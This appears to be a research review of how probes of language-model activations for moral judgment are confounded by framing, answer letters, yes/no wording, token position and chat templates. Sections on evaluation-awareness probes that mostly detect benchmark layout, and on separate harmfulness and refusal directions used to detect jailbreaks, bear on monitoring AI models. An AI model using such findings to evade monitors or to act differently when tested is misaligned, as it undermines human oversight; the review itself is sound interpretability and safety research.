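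In an example from *Game of Thrones*, the servant Hodor dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version praises his loyalty, while the condemning version describes how the family he served used him without his consent and left him to die. The phrase "these actions" therefore refers to Hodor's actions in the first version and the family's in the second, so a judge could consistently approve of one and condemn the other.

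A change of format must preserve the moral content, and these pairs don't. Part of the 12-logit shift could be a reasonable response to different facts, and a readout that scored both versions of the Hodor story the same would arguably miss a relevant difference. We can't tell from two examples how many of the 100 dilemmas have this problem, but they are reason enough not to treat the whole shift as an error.

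As a control, Konrad and colleagues matched the sympathetic and condemning tellings of ten dilemmas in length, style and emotional vocabulary. All ten still shifted in the expected direction, by 10.78 logits on average, so tone and length are unlikely to explain most of the effect. The matched tellings could, however, differ in the facts they state.

The names in 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas were replaced with labels such as "Diplomat W" to test whether the model was drawing on what it knew about famous characters. The average shift was 6.19 logits, compared with 8.96 with the original names. The names aren't necessary for the effect, but they may contribute to it. Someone who knows the series would probably still recognise the plot.

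A third control used 30 pairs of positive and negative descriptions of food, music, places and weather. At layer 25, the direction between the positive and negative versions had a cosine of 0.02 with the judgment direction, and −0.01 when the question about justified actions followed. Konrad and colleagues conclude that the pathway at this layer depends on moral content. That is plausible, though a question about justified actions makes little sense after a description of the weather. The cosine for these descriptions peaked at 0.14 at layer 32, so general sentiment may affect the answer in later layers.

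Konrad and colleagues replaced "Yes" and "No" with other answer pairs and recorded each pair's highest cosine with the framing direction. It was 0.31 for "Yes" and "No", 0.17 for "acceptable" and "unacceptable", 0.09 for "right" and "wrong", and 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified". The last value was the lowest of the nine evaluative pairs tested and barely above the 0.05 for "north" and "south", even though the prompt asks whether the actions were justified. Konrad and colleagues take the general pattern as a sign that the framing affects evaluation broadly, but much of the effect at this token may concern the particular word the model is about to produce. A moral readout built from "right" and "wrong" could show a much smaller framing effect in the same activations.

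Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote everyday dilemmas more strictly, changing the point of view but preserving the conflict, and 24.3% of models' verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits. Some of the shift in the fictional dilemmas is therefore probably due to the narrator alone.

A cleaner test would give the model each party's account of the same conflict and ask whether the narrator was at fault. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a model that sides with both narrators has made inconsistent moral judgments. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies this test to 1,591 conflicts at successive stages of training. A study of activations could apply it by checking whether the two narrators' moral scores contradict each other.

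### A framing that barely moves the moral score

Shi kept the facts of each scenario fixed and varied only the question. The two questions are whether the action is acceptable given a stated social rule and whether it is acceptable given the consequences. The 720 training examples are split evenly between the two questions and between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In three instruction-tuned models, Shi fitted one probe to predict which question was used and another to predict the verdict.

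Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the labelled verdict, and below 0.06 with the kind of question. The kind of question therefore hardly shifts this moral score, although it causes a large shift along Gemma's judgment direction.

The difference may come as much from the method as from the kind of framing. Shi trained the verdict probe on both questions, with the same share of acceptable conduct in each. Relying on which question was asked would only have caused errors, so training pushed the probe to ignore it. Konrad and colleagues took their judgment direction from the output weights, so it had no such training. Training a moral probe on balanced examples from several formats could therefore protect it against offsets between those formats, though not necessarily against offsets in new formats.

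Shi added the question direction to the activations of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. For acceptable acts, this raised the model's preference for "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by 2.0 logits with the rule question and lowered it by 0.6 logits with the consequences question. The framing can therefore affect the model's answer even when it is nearly absent from a trained moral score.

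## Multiple-choice and free-text framing

Many moral datasets turn each scenario into a choice between two lettered options, so the model's next token must be a letter. A probe trained on these prompts may learn the moral verdict, the answer letter, or a mixture of both.

### Probes for five ethical theories

Xu and colleagues trained their probes on ETHICS, which has separate scenarios for deontology (duties, and excuses for not fulfilling them), utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They tested six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a context, a question for its theory and a request to answer (A) or (B). The researchers read the activation at the last token and fitted a separate probe for each theory at each layer.

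In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on the moral theory they were trained on reached about 95% accuracy for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism. They were much less accurate on other theories. The deontology probe classified 67% of virtue items correctly, and the commonsense probe 51% of justice items, which is close to chance.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent ethics along a single good–bad dimension. But a constant offset between the questions could also explain the low accuracies, by pushing nearly all scores to one side of the threshold. Such an offset would make the probes confidently wrong about many scenarios, and the probes in the study did stay highly confident when they failed, with gaps of more than 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Reporting AUROC for each pair of theories would help tell the two explanations apart.

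After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two checks whose results count against their own probes. In the first, they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded scenarios correlated only weakly (the paper and its appendices give no figure), so rewording must have moved some scenarios' scores much more than others. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes partly rely on vocabulary specific to the ETHICS templates.

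In the second check, they added the probe directions to the activations. This changed the models' preference for A or B but didn't improve their ethical accuracy. They again reported no figures.

The way the researchers labelled the utilitarian items may explain this result. The label is 1 if scenario A is more pleasant and 0 if scenario B is. Randomizing the order of the scenarios stops a probe from succeeding by always favouring one position, but the label still matches the letter of the correct answer. By the last token, a model that is about to answer correctly has largely computed that letter. A probe that detected only the upcoming letter would therefore be about as accurate as the model's own answers. The appendix doesn't mention swapping the letters for the other four theories. If (A) always meant "yes" in those items, the letter would match the verdict there too.

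Adding a "letter A" direction to every prompt would push all answers towards A. This helps when A is correct and hurts when B is, so accuracy should stay about the same. The lack of improvement is only weak evidence that a direction encodes the letter, since pushing every verdict towards "acceptable" would also help on some items and hurt on others. The shift towards a letter is stronger evidence, because a direction that carried only moral content should not favour either letter when the options are in random order.

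However, the directions probably encode more than the answer letter. All five theories use the same two letters, so a direction that encoded only the letter should transfer well between them, unless the change of question also shifts its scores. A clearer test would swap the letters on the same item and check whether adding the vector still pushes the model towards A or instead pushes it towards the acceptable option, now labelled B.

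Xu and colleagues also report that models answered less consistently when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. They warn that harder scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency. Format could also contribute, because each theory has its own question, so at least one of the two probes has to score a prompt with a question that wasn't in its training data.

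### Recognising a question by its wording

Shi avoided the problem of letters by removing all option labels and measuring the model's preference for words such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable". But the probe that predicts whether a question appeals to a rule or to consequences had another weakness. Shi trained it on three of four sources of scenarios and tested it on the fourth:

| Source left out of training | Accuracy on that source | Cosine with the direction from all four sources |
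|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 100% | 0.731 |
| ETHICS commonsense | 100% | 0.777 |
| Moral Stories | 90% | 0.900 |
| ETHICS deontology | 51.7% | 0.835 |

The average over the first three is 96.7%. In the deontology set, both kinds of question open with "Given that" and an excuse, and differ only in what follows. Shi attributes the failure to this shared opening, which suggests that the probe classified questions from the other sources largely by their opening words. But some of the failure may be reasonable. One deontology question asks whether an excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule, and its counterpart asks whether the circumstances make the action acceptable despite a general prohibition. Both mention a rule, so a careful reader might also be unsure which one is about consequences.

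Shi takes the cosine of 0.835 as evidence that the direction stayed stable even where the probe failed. But the two directions share three quarters of their sources, so they would agree fairly well anyway. The lowest cosine in the table also belongs to a source with perfect accuracy, so cosine is a poor guide to the probe's accuracy here.

The probe's 59.4% accuracy on newly written questions was also lower than the 75.0% of a simple keyword rule. There were only 32 of these questions, so the probe's 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, which includes chance accuracy. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to how a moral question is posed, not that they have internalised two styles of moral reasoning.

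### What a yes or a no may express

A yes/no question has no option letters, but its answer still combines several things. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates them by asking about the same course of action in different ways. The table shows how a model that favours that course of action should answer.

| Question | Options as printed | Answer | Printed position of the answer | Verdict on the question |
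|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes / no | Yes | First | Affirmative |
| Do you approve? | no / yes | Yes | Second | Affirmative |
| Do you oppose? | yes / no | No | Second | Negative |
| Do you oppose? | no / yes | No | First | Negative |

For each printed order, Huang calculates a contrast d, the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" means endorsement minus the probability when "no" does. A model that treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites has d = 0. The contrasts for the two orders then give

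position effect = ½(d_yes first − d_no first)

word effect = ½(d_yes first + d_no first)

Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a contrast of −0.91 when it answered without reasoning first and "yes" came first. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies a contrast of −0.49 when "no" came first. In other words, it tended to say "no" whether Huang asked about approval or opposition. (Huang notes that these estimates rest on fewer complete sets of answers than planned.)

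The word and the verdict coincide in every row of the table, so these four questions can't separate a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards affirmative verdicts. Huang therefore added versions in which A and B stand for the two verdicts, and varied which letter stands for which. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, without reasoning, the yes/no contrast was only −0.08, but the bias towards affirmative verdicts was +0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Asking the opposite question, which is the usual check, would not have revealed this bias. Likewise, reversing the question that Konrad and colleagues asked their Gemma model wouldn't show whether its suspected bias towards "No" is a bias towards the word or the verdict.

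Huang measured only the models' outputs, in 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 dilemmas. But whatever changes an answer must have reached the last token's final activation first. Just before a forced answer, that activation may therefore contain

- the model's stance on the conduct
- the word or letter it is about to produce
- the printed position of the option it favours
- a leaning towards affirming or rejecting whatever the question asks.

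If acceptable conduct always goes with "yes", and "yes" always comes first, a probe can predict the moral label from the conduct, the answer word or the word's position. Training on every combination of answer word and position, with the same moral labels in each, would stop the word and position from predicting the label.

The answers also show how a constant offset can look like an interaction. Huang fits

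p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where θ is the model's stance, m is the push from the response format and s is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. Both p₊ and p₋ are probabilities of endorsing the course, with the format pushing towards it in one case and away from it in the other. Take m = s = 0.3. At θ = 0, where the model is undecided, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. At θ = 1 they are 0.99 and 0.91. The push is the same size, but the gap between the probabilities falls from 0.46 to 0.08. A format effect on answers will thus be most visible on contested dilemmas, even when it shifts an underlying linear score equally for all of them.

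### Layout crossed with context

The clearest experiment on multiple-choice layout concerns evaluation awareness, not morality. Researchers often train probes for it on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two factors in four sets of prompts:

- Benchmark questions in their usual layout came from three standard tests, two of them multiple-choice and one made up of maths word problems.
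- Chat messages in their usual form came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- Another language model rewrote suitable chat messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, to combine ordinary use with a benchmark layout.
- The opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dialogue test, stood in for evaluation in a casual form.

Devbunova trained one probe on only the first two sets, as earlier studies had done, and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

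| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages in a benchmark layout | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual evaluation prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe's classifications matched the layout almost perfectly at every layer Devbunova reports. Length is an unlikely explanation, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages. Formal tone did not matter either. When Devbunova had the chat messages rewritten in academic language without the layout, the probe classified almost none as evaluation. Smaller details of the layout did have an effect. Some early rewrites accidentally included answers, and the probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. With the answers removed, that rose to 94% to 95%.

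The standard direction may still have contained information about context despite these percentages. For example, a score might add 10 points for a benchmark layout and 2 for an evaluation context, with a threshold at 6. A rewritten chat message would then score 10 and count as evaluation, and a casual evaluation prompt would score 2 and count as ordinary use. Evaluation prompts would still score 2 points higher than ordinary ones within each layout, and computing AUROC separately for each layout would reveal this.

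Training on all four sets stops layout from predicting the label, much as Shi's balanced training stopped the kind of question from predicting the verdict. But the improvement from 94.5% to 7.2% probably overstates the benefit. The standard probe had never seen rewritten messages, while the four-set probe had trained on 80% of them and was tested only on the remaining 20%. The four-set probe may also have learned to recognise sources, since one language model wrote all the rewritten messages and MuTual supplied all the casual evaluation prompts. Those prompts are opening lines from a dialogue test, which makes them weak examples of evaluations, and Devbunova tested only one model. Testing on a third layout, absent from training, would better show whether the repair generalises.

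The layout of test items can also mislead researchers. Noël points out that the 400 items used to score evaluation-awareness probes contrast synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. On these items, even a direction built to carry no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a similar problem with probes meant to distinguish kinds of reasoning. Their accuracy fell from 100% to chance after the researchers removed from the activations everything that could be linearly predicted from the dataset, the number of options and the response length. The original accuracy is therefore not evidence of a reasoning signal, but the result doesn't rule one out. If each kind of reasoning came mainly from its own dataset, removing the dataset's effect would also remove any real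 difference in reasoning.

A study of moral scores would run the same risk if most of its unacceptable scenarios came from multiple-choice benchmarks and most of its acceptable ones from chats. If every scenario uses the same layout, the layout can't predict the moral label, but the probe may still fail on other layouts.

### Yes and no as a built-in contrast

Another approach uses both possible answers and needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it as contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to find out whether a model represents a statement as true. They complete each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and take the activation of each version. Let t(i) be 1 if "Yes" is the right answer to question i and −1 if "No" is. The activations are then roughly

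h(i, yes) = c(yes) + t(i)·v + r(i, yes)

h(i, no) = c(no) − t(i)·v + r(i, no)

where v is the truth direction and r is everything else. The largest difference between the two versions is usually the last word itself, c(yes) − c(no). To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and do the same separately for "No". This is centring by format, with the two endings as formats, and every question appears in both as the method requires. They also normalise each prompt template separately, which removes any constant that a template adds.

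CCS then fits a probe that turns the centred activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true. For each question, it minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second keeps the probe from minimizing the first by outputting 0.5 for every input. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the final score is the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.85. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

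Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. Its accuracy varied less from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points compared with 6.1. None of the datasets was about morality, but the result suggests that using both answers, and centring the activations for each separately, makes a readout less sensitive to the prompt.

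The main weakness of CCS is that centring doesn't remove interactions between the scenario and the ending. Suppose a model has a direction for agreeing with something violent. A violent scenario followed by "Yes" would lie at one end and the same scenario followed by "No" at the other, with the reverse for peaceful scenarios. A probe along this direction could satisfy both parts of the loss perfectly while measuring violence instead of truth or acceptability. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that once the difference between the endings is removed, the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested several such methods on tasks with two possible classifications, only one of which the prompt asked for. Most methods found whichever was more salient. Asking whether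 conduct is acceptable therefore doesn't guarantee that an unsupervised probe will measure acceptability.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models. In one dataset of 625 pairs, the two statements in each pair differ by the word "not". "Not" appears in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence alone is a weak indicator of harm. As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt".

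One of their measures, the contradiction index, is roughly the probability of agreeing with both statements or rejecting both:

CI = p(safe, yes)·p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no)·p(harmful, no)

The index is 0.20 when the two statements in a pair have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 for "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 for "No". If the probe agrees with both statements, at 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the average index differed by only 0.073 between the pairs built with "not" and a mixed set that included freely reworded pairs. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed the average index by 0.322, so the probe seems to respond to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra token.

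The small difference between the datasets is weaker evidence that rewording is harmless, because two averages can agree even if many individual scores change. A harmful statement such as "Women are too emotional to lead" is also false, so a probe designed to find truth could separate it from a safe statement without detecting harm. The results also don't extend to lettered options or free text, because every prompt in the study ends in "Yes" or "No".

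### From fixed choices to free text

No published experiment seems to have applied the same moral probe to the same scenarios framed both as multiple-choice questions and as requests for free text. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models' answers and of other concepts.

Huang also asked models to state their decisions on the dilemmas in their own words. Two other models sorted the responses and agreed on 99.3% of those that both scored. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the balanced yes/no results across the tested configurations. Free text and forced choice can rank dilemmas similarly once the effects of words and positions cancel. But similar answers don't mean that the same direction would fit the activations in both formats.

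Directions that work on fixed choices don't always carry over to free text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines directions that shift models' choices between two options for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. In free text, the sycophancy direction still worked as intended. Subtracting it lowered the average sycophancy score from 2.29 to 1.35, and adding it raised the score to 2.77. Subtracting the refusal direction lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered refusal slightly, to 2.51. Adding and subtracting the hallucination direction both raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. These results don't prove that the directions themselves change between formats, because later layers may also process the same vector differently when the model writes at length. Poulis and colleagues compared the directions of truth probes directly and found that instructions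 in the prompt did change them.

The best evidence for stability comes from Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*. They used generated stories to compute directions for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, including compassion and cruelty. For Qwen3-8B, they compared five formats: the story alone, the story after a description of the two concepts, the story as a user's message, and two versions with the story as the assistant's reply. The average cosines between formats were about 0.92 to 0.97, or angles of 23 to 14 degrees. Directions computed from separate halves of the stories had cosines of 0.994 to 0.995, so changing the format did turn the directions a little, but far less than the framings in Noël's study.

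None of the five formats is multiple-choice. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged the activations over the story's tokens after the first 50, where the model isn't about to output a letter or "yes" as its answer. A question placed after the story couldn't change these activations, whether it offered two options or asked for free text. The lack of a multiple-choice comparison therefore matters mainly for scores read after the question, which is where most moral studies read them.

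## Token position and the chat template

Most moral studies read the score at the last token of the prompt. A chat template adds several tokens after the user's message, so this last token belongs to the template rather than to the scenario or the question. The activations at these tokens contain different information, so the score depends on the token position as well as the direction w.

### One prompt, token by token

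Suppose a user writes "I kept a wallet that I found on a train. Was that acceptable?", and a simplified chat template adds the default system text "You are a helpful assistant." before the message. The table shows how the model processes this prompt.

| Token | What the model has read so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "helpful" in the system text | Part of the system text | The rest of the system text |
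| "wallet" | Someone kept a wallet | The rest of the sentence |
| "train" | The whole act, but no question | Probably a full stop |
| The question mark | The act and the question | Probably the end of the message |
| The marker that ends the user's turn | The complete message | Another template token, always the same one |
| The role label "assistant" | The complete message, and who speaks next | Another template token, always the same one |
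| The last template token | The whole prompt | The first word of the reply |

The activation at "helpful" is identical for every scenario because the scenario comes after it. At "train", the model has processed the whole act, but no request for a judgment has appeared yet.

The activation at "train" also starts as the vector for the word "train". Another scenario might end in "hospital" or "knife", so scores read at a scenario's last word can differ partly because of that word. The last template token, by contrast, is the same in every prompt, so any difference between scenarios must have reached it through attention.

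At that token, however, the activation also reflects the first word of the reply. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for simulating dialogues, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct begins most of its refusals with "I", while for harmless requests the most likely first word, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26. A probe fitted at this token to separate harmful from harmless requests could therefore succeed just by detecting that the reply will start with "I".

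### When one loaded word carries the average

Averaging over all tokens avoids having to pick one. If a text has n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ, the score of the average activation is

w·[(1/n) Σ hₜ] + b = (1/n) Σ (w·hₜ) + b

which is the average of the tokens' own projections, plus b. Suppose that in "She betrayed the woman" the word "betrayed" has a projection of 10 and the other three words have 0. The average is 2.5, and a single word supplies all of it. In a text of 40 tokens, the same word would contribute only 0.25.

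Template tokens make this dependence on length worse if they enter the average. With n scenario tokens whose projections average s, and k template tokens whose projections average a,

score = (n·s + k·a)/(n + k) + b

If s = 2, a = −1, k = 30 and b = 0, a scenario of 10 tokens scores −0.25 and one of 60 tokens scores 1, although the scenarios' own tokens have the same average projection. Centring by format can't fix this, because the template's effect depends on each scenario's length. In practice a would vary too, since template tokens after the scenario can attend to it. Averaging over only the scenario's tokens removes the problem, though the tokens before the scenario can still affect its activations.

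Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model with published training snapshots, to test how much such averages depend on loaded words. One set of 240 pairs contrasts a moral sentence with a neutral one that differs in a single loaded word. Another set of 200 pairs contrasts better and worse conduct using only mild words, whose moral weight depends on the rest of the sentence. These pairs exclude 47 strong words, such as "murder" and "torture".

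| Pairs | Example | Accuracy from the words alone | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loaded word | She betrayed / greeted the woman | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Mild words in combination | She lied to her parents to protect / humiliate her younger brother today | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The probe's accuracies are averages over the model's 16 layers after 36,000 training steps. Accuracy "from the words alone" comes from a classifier that is given only the words in a sentence, without their order or meaning. This classifier reaches 0.86 on the first set, so a high probe accuracy there is weak evidence of anything beyond vocabulary.

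Reblitz-Richardson gives two possible reasons for the drop from 0.96 to 0.77. The model may represent combinations of words less clearly, or averaging, which discards token order, may limit what a linear probe can recover. The mild pairs may also be harder, since most of them separate good conduct from bad, while the loaded pairs separate moral sentences from neutral ones. The 0.77 isn't a hard limit, because probes at the same stage of training reached about 0.83 in a stricter test, where they were trained on three kinds of mild pair and scored on the fourth. Reading the same pairs at the last token would show how much averaging lowers the score.

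In the fully trained model, accuracy in that stricter test was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for the word classifier. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model works out moral standing from context. The test rules out a probe that only memorised words, because the four kinds of pair have almost none of their differing words in common. But "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are all somewhat negative, so a model's vectors for them probably have something in common even without context. A probe could learn this shared negativity from one kind of pair and detect it in another, but the word classifier can't, because it treats all words as unrelated. A fairer baseline would average the tokens' starting vectors, which reflect what words mean but not their context. The mild pairs were easiest to separate in the middle layers, which suggests that context does contribute.

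*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* uses the same kind of average for six probes, one for each moral concern in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the six probe directions is about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral probes built the same way for properties such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but the paper does not establish whether it is moral content or the emotional charge of loaded words.

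The directions also depend on the texts used to compute them. In a larger model, the study recomputed the directions from 30 published vignettes, and the new directions had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original ones. With only five vignettes per concern, sampling error alone would keep these values low, so they don't show that the new wording changed the directions.

Another of the study's results seems to reflect the size of the activations. Probes for single concerns appeared to tolerate more random noise in the activations than probes for moral dilemmas did before their accuracy fell below 60% (5.0 against 3.8). When the study set the noise in proportion to the size of the activations, both kinds tolerated noise up to the highest level tested. The paper attributes the original difference to style, because the narrative dilemmas produce smaller activations than the short statements.

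### The last token of raw text

Yu and colleagues read only the last token of the text. They describe the input as the raw text of each Reddit post, which suggests that even their instruction-tuned models received no chat template. Without a template, that last token changes from post to post.

Reading the last token also creates a mismatch between fitting and testing. The moral directions came from one-sentence vignettes averaging 12 to 15 words, where the act fills the whole sentence. A Reddit post can end with a joke or a thank-you, some distance after the part that human annotators labelled as moral. In Qwen2.5-7B, the base model with the clearest separation, AUROC averaged 0.66 even at the best layer for each of the five concerns.

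In some layers the order was reversed, with the median post about a moral concern scoring below the median social-norm text. Averaged over the concerns, this happened in 33% of layers in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 4% of layers in the tuned version. An offset common to all texts can't reverse their order, so the direction may have changed between vignettes and posts, or the separation in those layers may have been too weak for its sign to be reliable. The mismatch in reading position could contribute to either, but so could the differences in topic and style.

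### Harmfulness and refusal a few tokens apart

The best evidence that nearby tokens can represent different concepts concerns harmful requests, not moral scenarios. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the activation at the last token of the user's instruction with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, in instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2's template, the prompt ends with the marker that closes the user's instruction, so the second activation is read at the last token of that marker.

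Harmfulness and refusal are hard to tell apart because chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues computed one cluster of activations from refused harmful requests and another from accepted harmless ones. They then checked which cluster the exceptions were usually closer to.

| Exception | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
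|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the instruction, the activations therefore group mainly by harmfulness, and at the end of the prompt they group mainly by whether the model refuses. The online summary *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that, of the nearby positions checked, only the last instruction token grouped requests by harmfulness. The directions for harmfulness and refusal are also nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1, according to a presentation by Zhao and colleagues.

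To test what each direction does, they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

The second half of this result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" resembles a refusal. The refusal direction might have kept the answer at "No" by making that word more likely, regardless of how harmful the model represented the cake as being. The result for a request to make a bomb is more informative. The model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which taken literally means that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. A direction that made requests seem more harmful should have made "Certainly"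 more likely. When a reader raised the ambiguity of "No", the researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly elicits refusal words directly.

The grouping at the end of the instruction may have its own confound. The example requests end in "cake" and "bomb", so part of the separation at that token could come from the words themselves. Adding the same neutral closing phrase to every request would test this.

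Still, the harmfulness signal helped detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. On jailbreaks that used persuasion, a detector based on Qwen2's harmfulness clusters was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harmfulness signal hardly changed after further training taught a model to accept harmful requests.

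### A different concept can't be calibrated away

Suppose a researcher wants to measure harmfulness but reads a score at the end of the prompt that reflects only refusal. The test set has 100 requests:

- 48 are harmful and refused
- 47 are harmless and accepted
- 3 are harmful and accepted
- 2 are harmless and refused

The score classifies 95 requests correctly, and its AUROC for harmfulness is about 0.95, but it is wrong about all five exceptions. A new threshold or scale doesn't help, because the three harmful requests that the model accepts have the same score as the 47 harmless ones, and any formula applied to the score will still give them all the same value. Changing the reading position can therefore do more damage than an offset while barely changing the usual measures of performance.

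Common ways of preparing data can hide the problem completely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), an influential study, estimates the probability of refusal at the last token by adding up the probabilities of typical opening words, such as the "I" of "I cannot". It then drops harmful requests with a refusal probability below one half, and harmless requests with one above, from its test and validation sets. This filtering makes sense in a study of refusal, but it removes the cases in which harmfulness and refusal differ, so performance on the remaining cases can't show which of the two a direction measures.

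Unlike recalibrating an old score, fitting a new probe can pick out a different direction in the activations. Clusters show the main way activations are grouped, but activations at the end of the prompt may still contain information about harmfulness in a less prominent direction. A new probe could be used to look for it if the training data included enough harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

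In moral questions, a score read at the last template token could follow either the verdict on the act or the upcoming "yes" or "no". Changing "Was that acceptable?" to "Was that wrong?", which reverses the answer but not the verdict, would show which one it follows. If the question comes after the scenario, a score read at the end of the scenario can't change with the question, so only the score at the template token can fail this test.

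The results on refusal also complicate comparisons between base and tuned models. Yu and colleagues found weaker separation in the tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Tuning may have weakened the moral directions, but it may also have taught the model to do some of its evaluation at the template tokens, which a reading from raw text would miss. Repeating the measurement with the template in place would help decide between these explanations.

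### Separating the parts of a template

A chat template adds tokens before the scenario, labels the speaker, often supplies a default system text, and ends the prompt with a different token. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction at the last token from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, all in a chat format with the system text "You are a helpful assistant." Because the calculation uses only one combination of template, system text and final token, it can't show which of them matters.

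The moral studies by Yu and colleagues, by Reblitz-Richardson and by Liga and colleagues (who gave even their tuned models raw text) can't separate these parts either. Scherbakov and colleagues made the closest comparison, and their concept directions rotated only slightly when a story was formatted as a user's message or an assistant's reply. But that result can't reveal an offset, and it comes from the story's own tokens, which the template tokens after the story can't affect.

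According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, removing all template tokens after the instruction makes chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This directly tests part of the template with the request held fixed, though it measures behaviour rather than an internal score. The researchers suggest that the model may form its decision to refuse at those tokens. Without a marker that ends the user's turn, the model may also be continuing the user's message, which would not show that it had decided to help.

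A moral study could separate the parts by running every scenario, with the same question, through a series of prompts that differ in one respect at a time:

| Version | In front of the scenario | After the question | What differs from the version above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Nothing | |
| B | Nothing | The last template token | The final token |
| C | Neutral filler text | The last template token | Added tokens in front |
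| D | Shorter filler, then the markers and label of a user's turn | The last template token | The role label and its markers |
| E | The default system text in place of the filler, then the same markers and label | The last template token | The content of the system text |
| F | As in E | The complete ending of the template | The signal that the user has finished and the assistant will reply |

The text in front should have the same number of tokens in versions C, D and E, so that these comparisons don't mix the effects of content and length. The idea for version B comes from work on truth probes, where Poulis and colleagues ran a control with the same final token in both formats.

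Researchers should read each prompt at two places, the last word of the scenario and the final token. At the scenario's last word, A and B must give the same score, as must E and F, because each pair differs only in later text, so comparing these scores is a way to check the software. Any change there between B and E must come from the text before the scenario. A change that appears only at the final token must involve the question, the template's ending or how the model combines information from the rest of the prompt at that token.

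The effects may interact. A role label might matter only when a system text precedes it, or the default system text might matter only when the model is about to reply. Testing more combinations would reveal such interactions but require more runs. Repeating the series with the matching base model would also help, because it has usually had much less training on chat markers. If an effect is equally large in the base model, it probably doesn't depend on the model processing the markers as turns in a conversation.

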